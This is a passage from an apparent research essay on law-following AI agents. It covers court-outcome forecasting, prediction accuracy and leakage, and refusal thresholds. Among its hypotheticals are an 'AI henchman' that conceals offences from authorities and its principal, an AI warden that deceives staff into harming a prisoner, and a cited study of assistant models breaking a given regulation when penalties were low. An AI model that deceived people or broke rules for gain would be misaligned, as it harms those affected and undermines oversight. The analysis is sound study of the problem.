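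The two ways of looking ahead can be hard to separate in practice. *Predicting, Up and Down*, an article based on a survey of nearly 200 sitting American judges, cites *Barnette* as a case in which a lower court anticipated a shift in a higher court's thinking. In 1942 the lower court refused to let West Virginia's schools compel children to salute the flag, although the Supreme Court had allowed such a rule two years earlier. The lower court argued that the earlier decision was wrong and noted that several Justices had publicly rejected it. The Supreme Court agreed with the lower court in 1943. An agent built on Dorf's principle could use the argument but not the number of Justices who had rejected the decision, even though both pointed to the right result.

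Some judicial tasks do require a forecast. *The Foreshadow Docket*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, examines emergency orders such as stays, which suspend a lower court's order, and preliminary injunctions like the one Amazon won. A judge who estimates which side will eventually win also has to estimate what the law will be by then. The essay argues that such an order is only a guess and creates no binding precedent. These guesses can be wrong. In 2022 the Supreme Court suspended a lower court's order against Alabama's electoral map, then upheld that order in 2023. An agent should also check how confident the court had to be, because an order granted on a "fair prospect" that one side would win does not establish that it will probably win.

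The essay also describes a disagreement about whether courts should look ahead in the same way when making ordinary rulings. Nina Varsava argues that if a higher court is going to decide a type of case differently whatever lower courts do, lower courts should follow the future rule so that similar people are treated alike. Richard Fallon replies, in effect, that judges at different levels work under different rules for identifying the law, and that lower courts must follow precedent until the Supreme Court changes it. Lawrence Solum says more bluntly that predictions about the Supreme Court "are not law". If Fallon is right, someone has to decide which rule an AI agent should use to identify the law, since the agent does not sit at any level of the court system.

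Following precedents that still stand seems the better default, at least when they forbid the act. The usual downside is that the agent refuses to do something courts will soon allow, but its user can still do it herself or bring a test case. The opposite mistake would be for large numbers of agents to act as if a precedent had been overruled when it still stood. The argument for following precedent is weaker when the precedent permits the act and the agent expects a court to overrule it. A careful lawyer would warn a client about that, and an agent should too, even if it then goes ahead.

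### What happened and what a court could prove

Real judges decide on the evidence presented to them, and most conduct never comes before a court. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a court that knew everything would condemn an act, a 5% chance that anyone brings the act to court and, if someone does, a 50% chance of proving what happened. The probability that a court will actually condemn the act is then 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 2%. A law-following AI needs the 90% figure, even though the bad man wants to know the 2%.

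Tax rules show that people can make the second kind of forecast and that lawmakers can require it. Under the provision reproduced by OpenJurist, the taxpayer's belief must concern only the chance of winning on the merits, not the chance that nobody will audit the return, that an auditor will miss the item, or that the government will settle. The international accounting standard, as the IFRS Foundation publishes it, requires companies to assume that the tax authority will examine everything it has a right to examine and will know all related information. These rules serve narrow purposes, one to define a defence to a penalty and the other to keep company accounts comparable. But in both cases, rule-makers could exclude the chance of escaping detection without settling a philosophical question about law.

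The imagined court knows all the facts, but the agent may not when it acts, so its forecast should weigh each possible version of the facts by how likely it is. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the person giving instructions owns the account she wants to use. If she does, it puts the chance of illegality at 0.1, and if she does not, at 0.95. Its overall figure should be (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.95), or 0.27. Many laws also make guilt depend on what a person knew or should have known, so the imagined court also has to know what the agent knew. O'Keefe and colleagues note that it may be harder to say whether an AI was negligent than whether it intended something, which would make this part of the forecast less reliable for an agent than for a person.

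The agent and a later court may also disagree about what happened. The Journal of Accountancy describes the same problem for tax advisers, who need authority for an aggressive position. It was unclear whether the authority must support the client's version of the facts or the version a court eventually finds, and a federal appeals court had to rule on the question. An agent deciding whether to act should start with its own honest estimate of the facts, provided its developer can check that it has not skewed the estimate to suit its user.

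The forecast is of what a court would "hold", so the agent has to predict whether the court would find the act lawful if it reached that question. A court may rule for a defendant because the claimant sued too late, or because the law gives officials immunity from lawsuits, without finding that the conduct was lawful. An agent that forecast only who would win would treat an official with strong immunity as someone who could hardly break the law.

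### Bribes, pardons and swing votes

O'Keefe and colleagues would also restrict what the agent may assume about its own power to influence the outcome. It should not count on bribing or intimidating judges or jurors, illegally hiding evidence, committing perjury, or persuading the president to issue a pardon. They say these tactics might save a defendant but don't seem to bear on whether the defendant's conduct was legal. They model this restriction on the *Erie* guess, in which a federal judge who knows that the swing vote on the state's supreme court is easily bribed may not use that knowledge.

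The example of the bribed justice comes from Sachs, who used it to make a less reassuring point. In the Catholic University talk he added that a federal court in the 1920s, deciding a case from Chicago, was not supposed to ask which side the gangster Al Capone preferred, even though Capone's preference could affect what the state judges did. Sachs concluded that no federal court makes the pure prediction that the theory of the *Erie* guess seems to require. He thinks the theory is confused. If state judges are making new law, predicting their decision is like predicting what the legislature will do, and nobody counts an expected statute as current law. If they are finding law that already exists, a federal judge can look for it herself. So the *Erie* guess is good evidence that judges can forecast under restrictions, but Sachs would say the restrictions work because judges already rely on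 an idea of what the law is.

Some of the restrictions follow from stating the question carefully and do not depend on a ban on illegal influences. The forecast excludes a pardon, which is lawful, because it forgives an offence without any court holding that the conduct was legal. The forecast also excludes the chances of escaping detection or reaching a settlement, because neither outcome is a ruling on the act.

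Bribery, threats, perjury and the illegal destruction of evidence can all change a court's ruling, so the wording of the forecast question does not exclude their influence. A developer can exclude it on legal grounds, because the law forbids these acts and in many cases lets a court set aside a judgment obtained through them. The developer can also exclude the influence of a judge's financial stake in the case, since the law would normally require that judge to step aside. These exclusions follow existing legal rules and don't require the developer to add a moral view of its own, at least where the courts are not under political control and the law still forbids such interference.

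Other influences are lawful but are not legal reasons. One side may have much better lawyers, or be able to choose a friendlier court. The public may be angry about the defendant's industry. A judge may have firm political views, or the president may be about to replace her. *Erie* gives some support for ignoring a litigant's choice of court, since the guess is meant to make that choice irrelevant. No general rule of law requires a forecaster to ignore the other influences. Dorf's distinction between reasons and votes would exclude many of them, but it is one scholar's view of how judges should behave. A legal realist would object that it discards some of the best evidence about what judges will do.

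It is also unclear where Dorf's line falls. It seems proper for a forecast to count a judge's textualism, because that is a view about legal reasons, but not her loyalty to a party. Yet the two may be correlated, and past votes alone may not show which one produced a ruling.

One compromise is to use the forecast only as a check. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, describes a judge with two duties, to get the law right and to avoid wasting the parties' money on a decision that a higher court will probably reverse. Her own judgment comes first, and the prediction only limits it. An agent could likewise read the law for itself and use the forecast to catch conclusions that no court would accept. But this brings back the independent legal judgment that the predictive approach was supposed to replace. The same problem arises if the developer excludes every influence except good legal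 argument. The agent would then be forecasting a perfect judge, and it could learn what she would hold only by working out the right answer itself.

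## How court decisions are forecast, and how accurately

Once a developer has decided which court, facts and influences count, the agent still has to estimate the probability. Political scientists were trying to predict Supreme Court rulings by formula in the 1950s, and computer scientists now call this work judgment prediction. Published accuracy figures range from about 60% to over 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in the text the programs were given and in how hard the cases were.

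### From case files to a probability

A forecasting program learns from past cases and their outcomes. Its builders give it each case as either a short list of features, such as the area of law and the type of party, or the text of the documents. The program looks for patterns that link these descriptions to the outcomes. The builders then give it cases they had held back, and for each one it returns a probability, such as 0.7 that an appeals court will reverse the lower court's decision.

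Most studies report accuracy, which is the share of cases where the program rated the actual outcome as most likely. This figure means little without a baseline. The US Supreme Court chooses its own cases and prefers to review rulings it suspects are wrong, so it reverses more often than it affirms. In the term that began in October 2024, someone who knew no law could have been right in 73% of cases by predicting "reverse" every time.

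An agent also needs good calibration, because it acts on the probability itself. Suppose two programs are each right 70% of the time. One gives every prediction a probability of 0.99 and the other gives every prediction 0.7. They have the same accuracy, but an agent using the overconfident one would treat doubtful questions as settled. The Brier score penalises this. It is the average of

(p − y)²

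where p is the forecast probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The overconfident program scores about 0.29 and the other 0.21.

Another measure, expected calibration error, groups forecasts with similar probabilities and compares each group's average forecast with how often the event occurred. If a court reverses 73% of the time, a program that gives every case a 73% chance of reversal has almost no calibration error, but it is useless for telling which cases are more likely to be reversed. A good forecaster has to beat the baseline as well as be well calibrated.

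### The early systems

The best-known early test was a contest to predict the Supreme Court's decisions in the term that began in October 2002. Theodore Ruger and three colleagues built a statistical model that used six facts about each case: which appeals court it came from, the area of law, the type of party on each side, whether the ruling below was liberal or conservative, and whether the party appealing had made a constitutional claim. They compared it with 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, who predicted only cases in their own fields. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, recounts that the model got 75% of cases right and the experts 59%. Letting the experts vote on each case raised their score to 66%. The model and the experts did about equally well at predicting the votes of individual justices.

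The model worked only for one group of nine justices. It used its predictions for some justices to help predict others, so a single retirement could disable it. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016) points out that nobody could test it on rulings from before 1994 or after 2005, when the Court had different members. In that paper, Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman present a model that keeps working when the membership changes. It retrains as it moves through the Court's history and predicts each term from earlier ones. According to results quoted in Eliot's *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020), the new model correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9% of some 240,000 justices' votes from 1816 to 2015. Over the last century of that period, it beat its baseline by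 nearly five percentage points.

In 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported that a program could tell from the wording of European Court of Human Rights cases whether the court had found a violation, with an average accuracy of 79%. They had balanced their sample so that guessing would score 50%. Many people took the result as a sign that machines could predict judges' decisions, but the text came from judgments the court published after deciding the cases.

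### Text written after the decision

Researchers rely on judgments because they can rarely get the claim forms and other papers the parties file before the decision. But a judge writes the judgment after deciding the case, and she selects and describes the facts to support her decision. If a worker has lost, the judgment may say he "failed to" prove something. A program that picks up on such phrases is using text that already reveals the result, a problem researchers call leakage.

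Masha Medvedeva, a researcher who has tested such programs, has made this criticism of the whole field. She and Pauline McBride concluded in 2023 that relatively few of the field's studies strictly predict future judgments, and that the rest mostly identify or classify outcomes that courts have already reached, according to *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026). In 2021 Medvedeva and other colleagues trained models on documents from before the European court's judgments, and performance fell. Watson and colleagues note that leakage may not explain the whole drop, because documents from before a judgment can lack facts that the judge later relied on.

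Watson and colleagues collected 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They had models predict whether each claim won, lost or ended some other way, using a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts. A language model had written the summaries from the judgments and was told to leave out the outcome, but human reviewers still found hints of it in about a quarter of the test claims.

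The best model scored 0.62 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives the three outcomes equal weight. Law PhD students who specialised in employment law scored about 0.51 when given the same material. The researchers then trained a model on only 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the result, 4% of the phrases in the original model. It scored 0.56, which was still higher than the students' score.

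When the researchers removed those phrases and retrained the original model, its score fell only from 0.623 to 0.616. They conclude that judgments cleaned this way still contain useful evidence. That may be right, but a language model picked out the phrases, and on a sample of 30 it agreed with a law professor only 53% of the time. The summaries also still came from facts that a judge had chosen after deciding the case. Some of the remaining accuracy could therefore come from leakage that the list of phrases missed.

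The highest scores deserve particular suspicion. McBride notes in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies* that advocates cite systems that score above 90%, but that systems tested with an appropriate set-up usually score lower.

Large language models add another source of leakage, because their training data include much of the published law and commentary on it. A model asked to "predict" a 2019 ruling may have memorized it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found that the strongest models could often identify what a case had decided from its citation alone. Hiding names and citations lowered models' scores by at most 5.7 percentage points on the main test, so they did not depend on this knowledge. The standard safeguard, according to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), is to compare a model's performance on events from before and after its training cutoff.

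### Testing language models on new rulings

In one of the most careful tests of this kind, Stiglitz, a law professor at Cornell, further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model that Meta released in July 2024, on Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. He tested it on the term that began in October 2024, so the model could not have seen the rulings. For each case, it received material from the lower court's decision, the parties' briefs and the transcript of oral argument, where the justices question the lawyers. It estimated the probability that each justice would vote to reverse, and a simulation combined these into a probability that the Court would reverse.

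Stiglitz also reran two older models on the same term and compared all the models with the players of FantasySCOTUS, an online league for predicting the Court's decisions. The league has run since 2009. *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions*, by Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, draws on more than 600,000 predictions that over 7,000 people made there.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
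|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| The same model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| FantasySCOTUS players | 81% | 76% |
| The model by Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, rerun | 68% | 75% |
| Ruger and colleagues' model, adapted and rerun | 68% | 72% |
| Always predicting "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

Stiglitz's model beat the human players at predicting case outcomes, but not votes. The players had the advantage of being able to read commentary and wait until just before the ruling, while the model had to predict as soon as the argument ended. The model got 46 of the 56 cases right, and always predicting "reverse" would have got 41. With so few cases, chance alone could move the model's score by about ten percentage points in either direction, and Stiglitz also warns about the sample size.

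The model correctly predicted 39 of the 41 cases that the Court reversed, but only 7 of the 15 that it affirmed. Stiglitz thinks the model defaults to "reverse" when the other evidence is weak. That is a sensible way to maximise accuracy, but an agent cannot use it to determine whether an act is lawful, because there is usually no lower court ruling to reverse or affirm.

The model's accuracy without transcripts of oral argument matters even more for an agent. It fell to 71% on cases, slightly below the score for always predicting "reverse". Stiglitz's best result relied on those transcripts, which come from a stage of a dispute that most of an agent's decisions will never reach. The shopper's agent in the kettle example has no transcript or briefs to read, and no judge has found the facts.

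The model's calibration on votes was encouraging, with an expected calibration error of 0.058, meaning that its probabilities were off by about six percentage points on average. Its Brier score was 0.17, a substantial improvement on the roughly 0.23 that a forecaster would have scored by giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal. Stiglitz uses an easier baseline, a forecaster who is always certain of a reversal and scores 0.35, which makes the improvement look larger. The model was also right in every case where it was at least 75% confident. This suggests that an agent could trust its confident forecasts more than the rest, if the pattern holds in a larger sample.

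Leakage is still possible through the other advanced language models that Stiglitz used to extract the relevant information from the court papers. If any of them had been trained on text from after the rulings, hints of the outcomes could have entered his model's input.

A simpler method is to ask an existing language model for a forecast without training it further. Stiglitz reports that Amit Haim and colleagues did this for the 2023 term and got between 76% and 82% of cases right, depending on the model, slightly below the human crowd that year. Stiglitz could not tell how well calibrated those forecasts were. Language models do not always give usable probabilities. In *Commit or Abstain?*, a small model called Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.504 when choosing among legal holdings, a different task from forecasting rulings. Training on 10,000 examples with correct answers cut the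 error to 0.023. This shows that a developer should check a model's stated confidence before letting an agent rely on it, and that training can sometimes make that confidence more accurate.

Isolated successes are much weaker evidence of accuracy than these tests. National Law Review describes an experiment in which three commercial legal AI products predicted the outcome of *Chatrie v. United States*, a pending Supreme Court case about police demands for the location data of phones near a crime. All three predicted a reversal, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. Always predicting "reverse" would have given the same answer, so even a correct prediction would have been very little evidence of forecasting skill.

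### Forecasting ordinary lawsuits

The Supreme Court hears fewer than sixty argued cases in a typical recent term, and most of them have little to do with what a shopping agent does day to day. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) studied 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in twelve US states. Each time a party or the court filed a document, their model forecast whether the claimant would win, lose or settle, using only the documents filed so far. They tested the model on later cases than those it was trained on.

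The forecasts were right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. When the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right at least 95% of the time, but only about one document in twenty received such a forecast. For probabilities in the middle of the range, it was right about half the time. The typical lawsuit is thus much harder to forecast than the headline Supreme Court figures suggest, though choosing among three outcomes is also harder than choosing between two.

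The best evidence was how courts had resolved the most similar earlier cases. Once the model had those outcomes, information about the judge and the law firms added little. Lera and colleagues warn, however, that a judge's influence may already show up in the outcomes of the similar cases, and that a lawyer may plead a case differently because of the judge she expects. So although the result suggests that a forecaster can do well without knowing who the judge is, it may not favour Hart over the realists.

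Adding details about the facts, similar cases, judges and lawyers improved forecasts by up to nine points where the outcome was already fairly clear, but did not improve them where it was most uncertain. Forecasts for cases of a given length also did not become more certain as documents accumulated. Lera and colleagues cannot say whether the law left these disputes open or the parties knew things that were not on file. Either way, an agent that uses forecasting only in hard cases will use it where these forecasts were weakest.

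The outcomes in the study also differ from the ones an agent needs. A "loss" includes a dismissal on procedural grounds, and a settlement contains no ruling. To train a model on what courts hold, someone would have to separate the rulings on the merits from the rest.

### Predicting a judge and deciding like one

A language model can also answer a legal question as if it were the judge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) quotes the justice asking, "do you think we should ask Claude to decide this case?" Claude is a language model made by Anthropic. If a lawyer instead asked it how Justice Alito would vote, the best answer might be different, because the justice may not vote for the side with the best legal argument.

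In "Judge AI" (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the ruling under appeal agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent did not. Posner and Saran found the reverse for GPT-4o, and prompting it to behave more like a human judge made little difference.

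GPT-4o's decisions would have been systematically wrong as forecasts of what those 31 judges would do, though some people would prefer them because GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Newer models may behave differently, but the experiment shows why a developer cannot assume that a model with good legal judgment will also predict courts well.

The opposite mistake is possible too. In *Thompson v. United States*, decided in the 2024 term, the Supreme Court considered whether a statute against "false" statements also covers misleading ones. Stiglitz's model predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, probably because they usually side against criminal defendants. Both voted to reverse, and Stiglitz suggests that their commitment to the statute's wording outweighed that tendency. A program that only applied a textualist reading of the statute might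 have predicted those two votes better.

In "Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges" (2025), Jonathan Choi reported that models' own judgments on questions of legal interpretation depended heavily on how he phrased the prompt, how he extracted the answer and which model he used. An agent might therefore get one answer when it asks whether ordering the kettle is "unauthorized access" and another when it asks whether the shopper "may use" the agent.

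A forecast can be just as sensitive to wording, but it is easier to check. A developer can word the same question about a pending case in twenty ways, see how much the probability changes, and find out which wording came closest once the court rules. The developer must also check that the agent is forecasting. If its answers match what it would decide as a judge even where courts are known to rule otherwise, it is probably relying on its own judgment.

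McBride argues that such programs do not reason legally, even when their output looks like legal reasoning, because they only reproduce patterns in their training data. Her objection matters a great deal if a court wants a machine to decide cases, but less for forecasting, where a program can be useful however it works, as long as it is accurate on the kind of questions it will be used for. That condition is hard to meet because the cases researchers can score are unlike most of what an agent does.

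### Acts that never reach a court

In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why the disputes that courts decide are not a fair sample of all disputes. Going to trial costs money, so both sides gain by settling if they roughly agree on who would win. They go to trial when they disagree by enough to outweigh the savings from settling.

Suppose a claimant is suing for $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000. If the claimant puts her chance of winning at 70%, she expects a trial to bring her $70,000 less her costs, or $55,000, and will not settle for less. If the defendant puts her chance at 30%, he expects to lose $30,000 plus his costs and will not pay more than $45,000. They cannot agree on a settlement, so the case goes to trial. Now suppose the evidence strongly favours the claimant, and she puts her chance at 95% while he puts it at 85%. She will accept anything above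 $80,000 and he will pay up to $100,000, so they settle.

Large disagreements are most likely when a case is close to the legal line, where a small difference in reading the evidence changes the expected result. Close cases therefore make up a larger share of trials than of disputes. Priest and Klein predicted that claimants would win about half of trials, however demanding the legal standard, under certain conditions, such as equal stakes and reasonably accurate predictions by the parties. Later studies have found that courts do hear a selected set of disputes, but that win rates often differ from half. Stiglitz's forecasts fit the same general pattern, since few of the Supreme Court's cases looked like sure losers and most had a probability of reversal somewhat above half. He attributes the tilt toward reversal partly to the Court's habit of taking cases it wants to reverse.

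An agent mostly deals with conduct that nobody has complained about, where the distortion can be much larger. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 acts, 2,000 (2%) are unlawful. People sue over 200 of the acts, and courts find that 100 of those were unlawful. A model trained on these lawsuits will estimate a 0.5 chance that an ordinary act is unlawful if it has no other information about the act. The true chance is 0.02.

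Details about the act can improve the forecast, but they do not remove the distortion. Suppose that whether people sue depends only on whether the act was unlawful, and not on the other details the model sees. Then the correction is simple to state in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

true odds = model's odds × (2 / 98)

A forecast of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The correction reduces the odds to about 0.18 to 1, a probability of about 0.16. The forecast would have to be 0.98 for the act to be as likely illegal as legal after the correction.

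A model with this problem could still be perfectly calibrated on new lawsuits while greatly overestimating the chance that an ordinary act is illegal, because researchers would be testing it on the same selected kind of case it had learned from. To correct the forecast, a developer would need to know the 2%, and court records do not contain it. Someone would have to take a random sample of everyday acts and have lawyers assess them, which requires the legal judgment that forecasting was meant to avoid.

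The problem is less severe than the example suggests, for two reasons. A general language model is also trained on statutes, official guidance and contracts, which give it evidence about ordinary conduct beyond lawsuits. And if the agent forecasts only in hard cases, the acts it asks about will be more like the ones that people litigate. But if the agent learned to recognise hard cases from lawsuits, it may misclassify acts that no lawyer would find difficult.

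### Reasons that never reach the page

Even when a court decides a case, its published opinion may not fully record why the judges ruled as they did. The Lawfare workshop proceedings cite the legal scholar Courtney Cox for the point that opinions often deliberately omit parts of the judges' reasoning.

The omission does little harm when a new case closely resembles old ones, because a model can still learn from their outcomes. It does more harm when the facts change. Suppose a court rules for the maker of a shopping agent because the store's warning was too vague. Two of the three judges also believed that the statute did not cover such agents at all, but left this out of the opinion to keep the third judge's support. If another store then writes a clear warning, a model that learned from the opinion will predict that the agent's purchase is illegal, but the same court will allow it.

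The lack of reasons is a problem for the agent's user too. According to Watson and colleagues, Floris Bex and Henry Prakken, who study computer models of legal argument, argued in 2021 that programs that predict court decisions are valuable less for their predictions than for the reasons that come with them. If the agent refuses to buy the kettle and says only that a court would probably forbid it, the shopper doesn't learn which rule she would be breaking, what she could change to comply, or how to argue that the agent is mistaken. When the forecast is based on similar past cases, nobody can tell from the probability alone whether the agent has found a relevant legal similarity or picked up an old bias of the courts.

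Older AI techniques are better at giving reasons. Lawfare's proceedings describe argument graphs, which set out each step in a legal argument and its links to the conclusion, so a person can inspect the steps one at a time. Researchers have built them for American trade secrets law and for the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights. Others are trying to combine such methods with language models. A language model can also write an explanation of its forecast, but the explanation may be convincing even if it had no influence on the probability the model gave. A developer would therefore have to test whether the probability changes when the facts cited in the explanation change.

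## From a probability to a decision to act or refuse

Suppose the shopper's agent estimates a 30% chance that a court would hold the kettle order unlawful. To decide whether to place the order, the agent also needs to know how bad it would be to break the law and how bad it would be to refuse for no good reason.

### The refusal threshold

Call the cost of doing something unlawful V, for violation, and the cost of refusing something lawful R, for refusal. Assume for simplicity that a correct decision costs nothing. If p is the probability of illegality, acting has an expected cost of p × V and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R. Refusing is cheaper when

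pV > (1 − p)R

Adding pR to both sides gives p(R + V) > R, so the agent should refuse when

p > R / (R + V)

The fraction on the right is the refusal threshold. If an unlawful act is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and the agent refuses to order the kettle. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the agent orders it.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. A ratio of 99 to 1 lowers it to 1%, but no finite ratio lowers it to zero. A developer who wanted an agent never to risk illegality would have to treat V as infinite. The agent would then refuse almost everything, because an honest forecast is rarely exactly zero.

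Forecasting errors change the decision only when they move p across the threshold. For example, the model trained on lawsuits forecasts 90% when the true chance is about 16%. With a threshold of 50%, that error makes the agent refuse something it should have done. If the threshold were 10%, the agent would refuse even with an accurate forecast.

When an agent is widely used, a million orders may depend on the answer to one legal question. If the facts are the same each time, a forecast of 8% means there is an 8% chance that all the orders are unlawful, not that about 80,000 of them are. The threshold for refusing stays the same if the harm from acting unlawfully and the harm from refusing lawful orders both grow in proportion to the number of orders. But the threshold should be lower if a million violations would do more than a million times the harm of one, as they may if they ruin a business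 before any court can rule.

### Law as a price

An agent could also do without a threshold and, like Holmes's bad man, treat the law only as a set of penalties to weigh against gains. It would multiply each penalty by the chance of incurring it, and act whenever the gain was larger.

Casey (2017) argues in *Amoral Machines* that companies will build their robots to do the same. He was answering philosophers and engineers who wanted to give self-driving cars a moral code. In his example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road, and the car must either hit them or swerve so sharply that it overturns with its passenger inside. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its car causes whether or not it was at fault. Compensating one passenger costs less than compensating five teenagers, so the profitable car swerves. Where the law recognises contributory negligence as a defence,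 the company owes nothing to victims whose own carelessness helped cause the accident. It would then owe the teenagers nothing, so the profitable car hits them, even though the moral situation is the same in both places.

Casey compares the robot's calculation to the American judge Learned Hand's negligence test, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the probability of an accident times the loss it would cause. Hand's test counts the loss to society, while a profit-maximising company counts only what it expects to pay.

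This calculation also requires a different forecast, of how likely the act is to actually end in condemnation. In the earlier example, that probability was only 2.25%, even though a fully informed court would condemn the act with 90% probability. If the penalty is $10,000, the expected penalty is $225. An agent that treats law as a price would do the act for any gain above $225, while an agent that applies a refusal threshold of 10%, or even 50%, to the 90% figure would refuse.

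Casey's claim is mainly a prediction about companies, and he admits that insurance, bad publicity and uncertain courts complicate it. His main real-world example is Tesla, which designed its Autopilot system to keep close to the posted speed limit instead of working out the most ethical speed for each road. But a company that regarded the limit as binding would have done the same, so the example does not show that Tesla was treating the law as a price. Casey also wants citizens to change the law until even an amoral machine has reason to behave well.

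In *Remedies for Robots*, Lemley and Casey (2019) explain how a programmer would make a robot either treat a law as a ban or weigh the penalty for breaking it against the benefit. To ban running red lights, the programmer can write an instruction such as "if the light is red, do not enter", or attach an infinite penalty to entering. To make the robot weigh the two, the programmer attaches a finite penalty that reflects the small chance of a fine and the greater risk of a crash. The robot will then run the light whenever the benefit exceeds the penalty.

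They expect most robots to work with prices, because real prohibitions have exceptions that programmers cannot list in advance. A car that may never run a red light cannot run one to avoid an oncoming truck. This objection is weaker against an agent that forecasts court rulings, because a court would consider whether the emergency excused the driver, and the forecast would reflect that. O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that language models can now read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate every exception into code.

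Setting the right prices is hard too. In the standard economic theory, the penalty times the probability of detection should equal the harm. If an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities detect 5% of such acts, the penalty should be $20,000. Lemley and Casey think robots are better suited to this arithmetic than people are, but someone still has to estimate how many violations go undetected and what juries will award. The robot must also be designed to take the penalty into account. A parole program built only to minimise reoffending will ignore a fine of any size. And juries punish companies that write down a monetary value for human life, so including that value in software can increase what the company has to pay.

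### Law as a bar

The other way to use the forecast is to have the agent refuse any action whose probability of being illegal, p, exceeds the threshold, no matter how much its principal stands to gain.

O'Keefe and colleagues want this attitude because an agent that obeys the law only when the expected penalty outweighs the gain from breaking it would be an AI henchman. They compare it to a drug smuggler who obeys traffic laws because a police stop would hurt him far more than speeding would help. Such an agent has a reason to conceal its offences, because a lower chance of detection means a lower expected penalty. It might even hide them from its principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them.

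Their argument is strongest for government work, where an unlawful act may carry no financial penalty. They imagine a state prisoner who needs daily medicine to protect his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. He can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably cover the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, he cannot sue it under that statute, which allows suits only against a "person". In their example, the state is immune, and the staff who withheld the medicine are not liable because the agent deceived them. Nobody pays damages, although the act violates a clearly established constitutional right.

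Casey would presumably want to change the law so that the state has to pay. That would help the prisoner, but legislators would have to close every such gap before an agent exploited it. Damages paid from public funds may also do little to deter an official who wants the unlawful act done. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore keep agents out of certain government roles unless tests first showed that they rigorously follow the law, much as existing rules keep some convicted criminals out of sensitive posts.

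O'Keefe and colleagues' case for a bar is less certain in the private sector, but it challenges Casey's assumption that robotics companies are duty-bound to maximise profit. They note that American company directors breach their duty of good faith if they intentionally cause the company to break the law, so directors are not free to choose lawbreaking because it is profitable, though some will do it anyway. A bar would also save public money and protect privacy, since the government would have less reason to investigate what people's agents were doing.

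*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers penalties on the agents themselves, such as disabling them or confiscating their assets, and finds them hard to design. An agent built to take Hart's internal point of view would comply even without such penalties, and might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. A refusal threshold also makes an agent comply without penalties, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent respect a law's purpose, because the forecast reflects that purpose only as far as the court would.

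Some current models treat rules as binding, but others do not. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants for a company. Each assistant's instructions included an environmental regulation on large purchases, and the certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Under identical conditions, the models' compliance rates differed by as much as 46 percentage points. Some models obeyed however the researchers worded the regulation, while others broke it when the penalty was low or the wording was not a command. Stating a penalty could even encourage violations by leading models to treat the duty as a calculation. The study covered only one kind of task, but the assistants had been given the rule, so an inability to find the law does not explain the violations.

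If the agent sets R for itself, a large enough profit can again lead it to break the law. Suppose V is $100,000 and a deal would earn the agent's principal $1 million. If the agent counts the lost profit as the cost of refusing, the threshold rises to 1,000,000 / 1,100,000, or about 91%, and the agent will accept a 90% chance of breaking the law. To prevent this, the developer has to fix the ratio of V to R for each kind of act and stop the agent from adjusting it as the profit grows. A tester can check this by offering a larger reward for the same act and seeing whether the agent changes its answer. The ratio can still differ between buying kettles and ordering medicine for a hospital, where a needless refusal could harm a patient.

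### How much legal risk to allow

O'Keefe and colleagues ask when an agent should be able to do something it predicts may be unlawful. Their answer is "probably not 'never'", at least for some laws. People do not expect perfect compliance from one another, partly because it is hard to predict how a law will apply to particular facts. Legal systems also probably need some disobedience in order to develop. The difficulty of prediction is a good reason to let an agent take small risks. The need for disobedience is a weaker reason, since people can test a law themselves and defend their choice in court.

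The acceptable risk depends on how important the law is. For an order to kill someone, a developer might set V at 999 times R, which gives a threshold of 0.1%. For a minor rule about the format of an invoice, setting V equal to R might be reasonable.

In *PAVE* (2026), a design for AI characters in simulated societies, a character first scores how legitimate it would be to break a rule, such as the duty to yield to an emergency vehicle. If the score is below a set level, the character must comply, however large the benefit of breaking the rule. Above that level, it weighs the benefit against the risk and other considerations. This allows justified exceptions, but the character's own assessment of legitimacy determines when they apply. An agent built on the predictive approach would use a court forecast instead of that assessment.

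### Asking, consulting and finding another way

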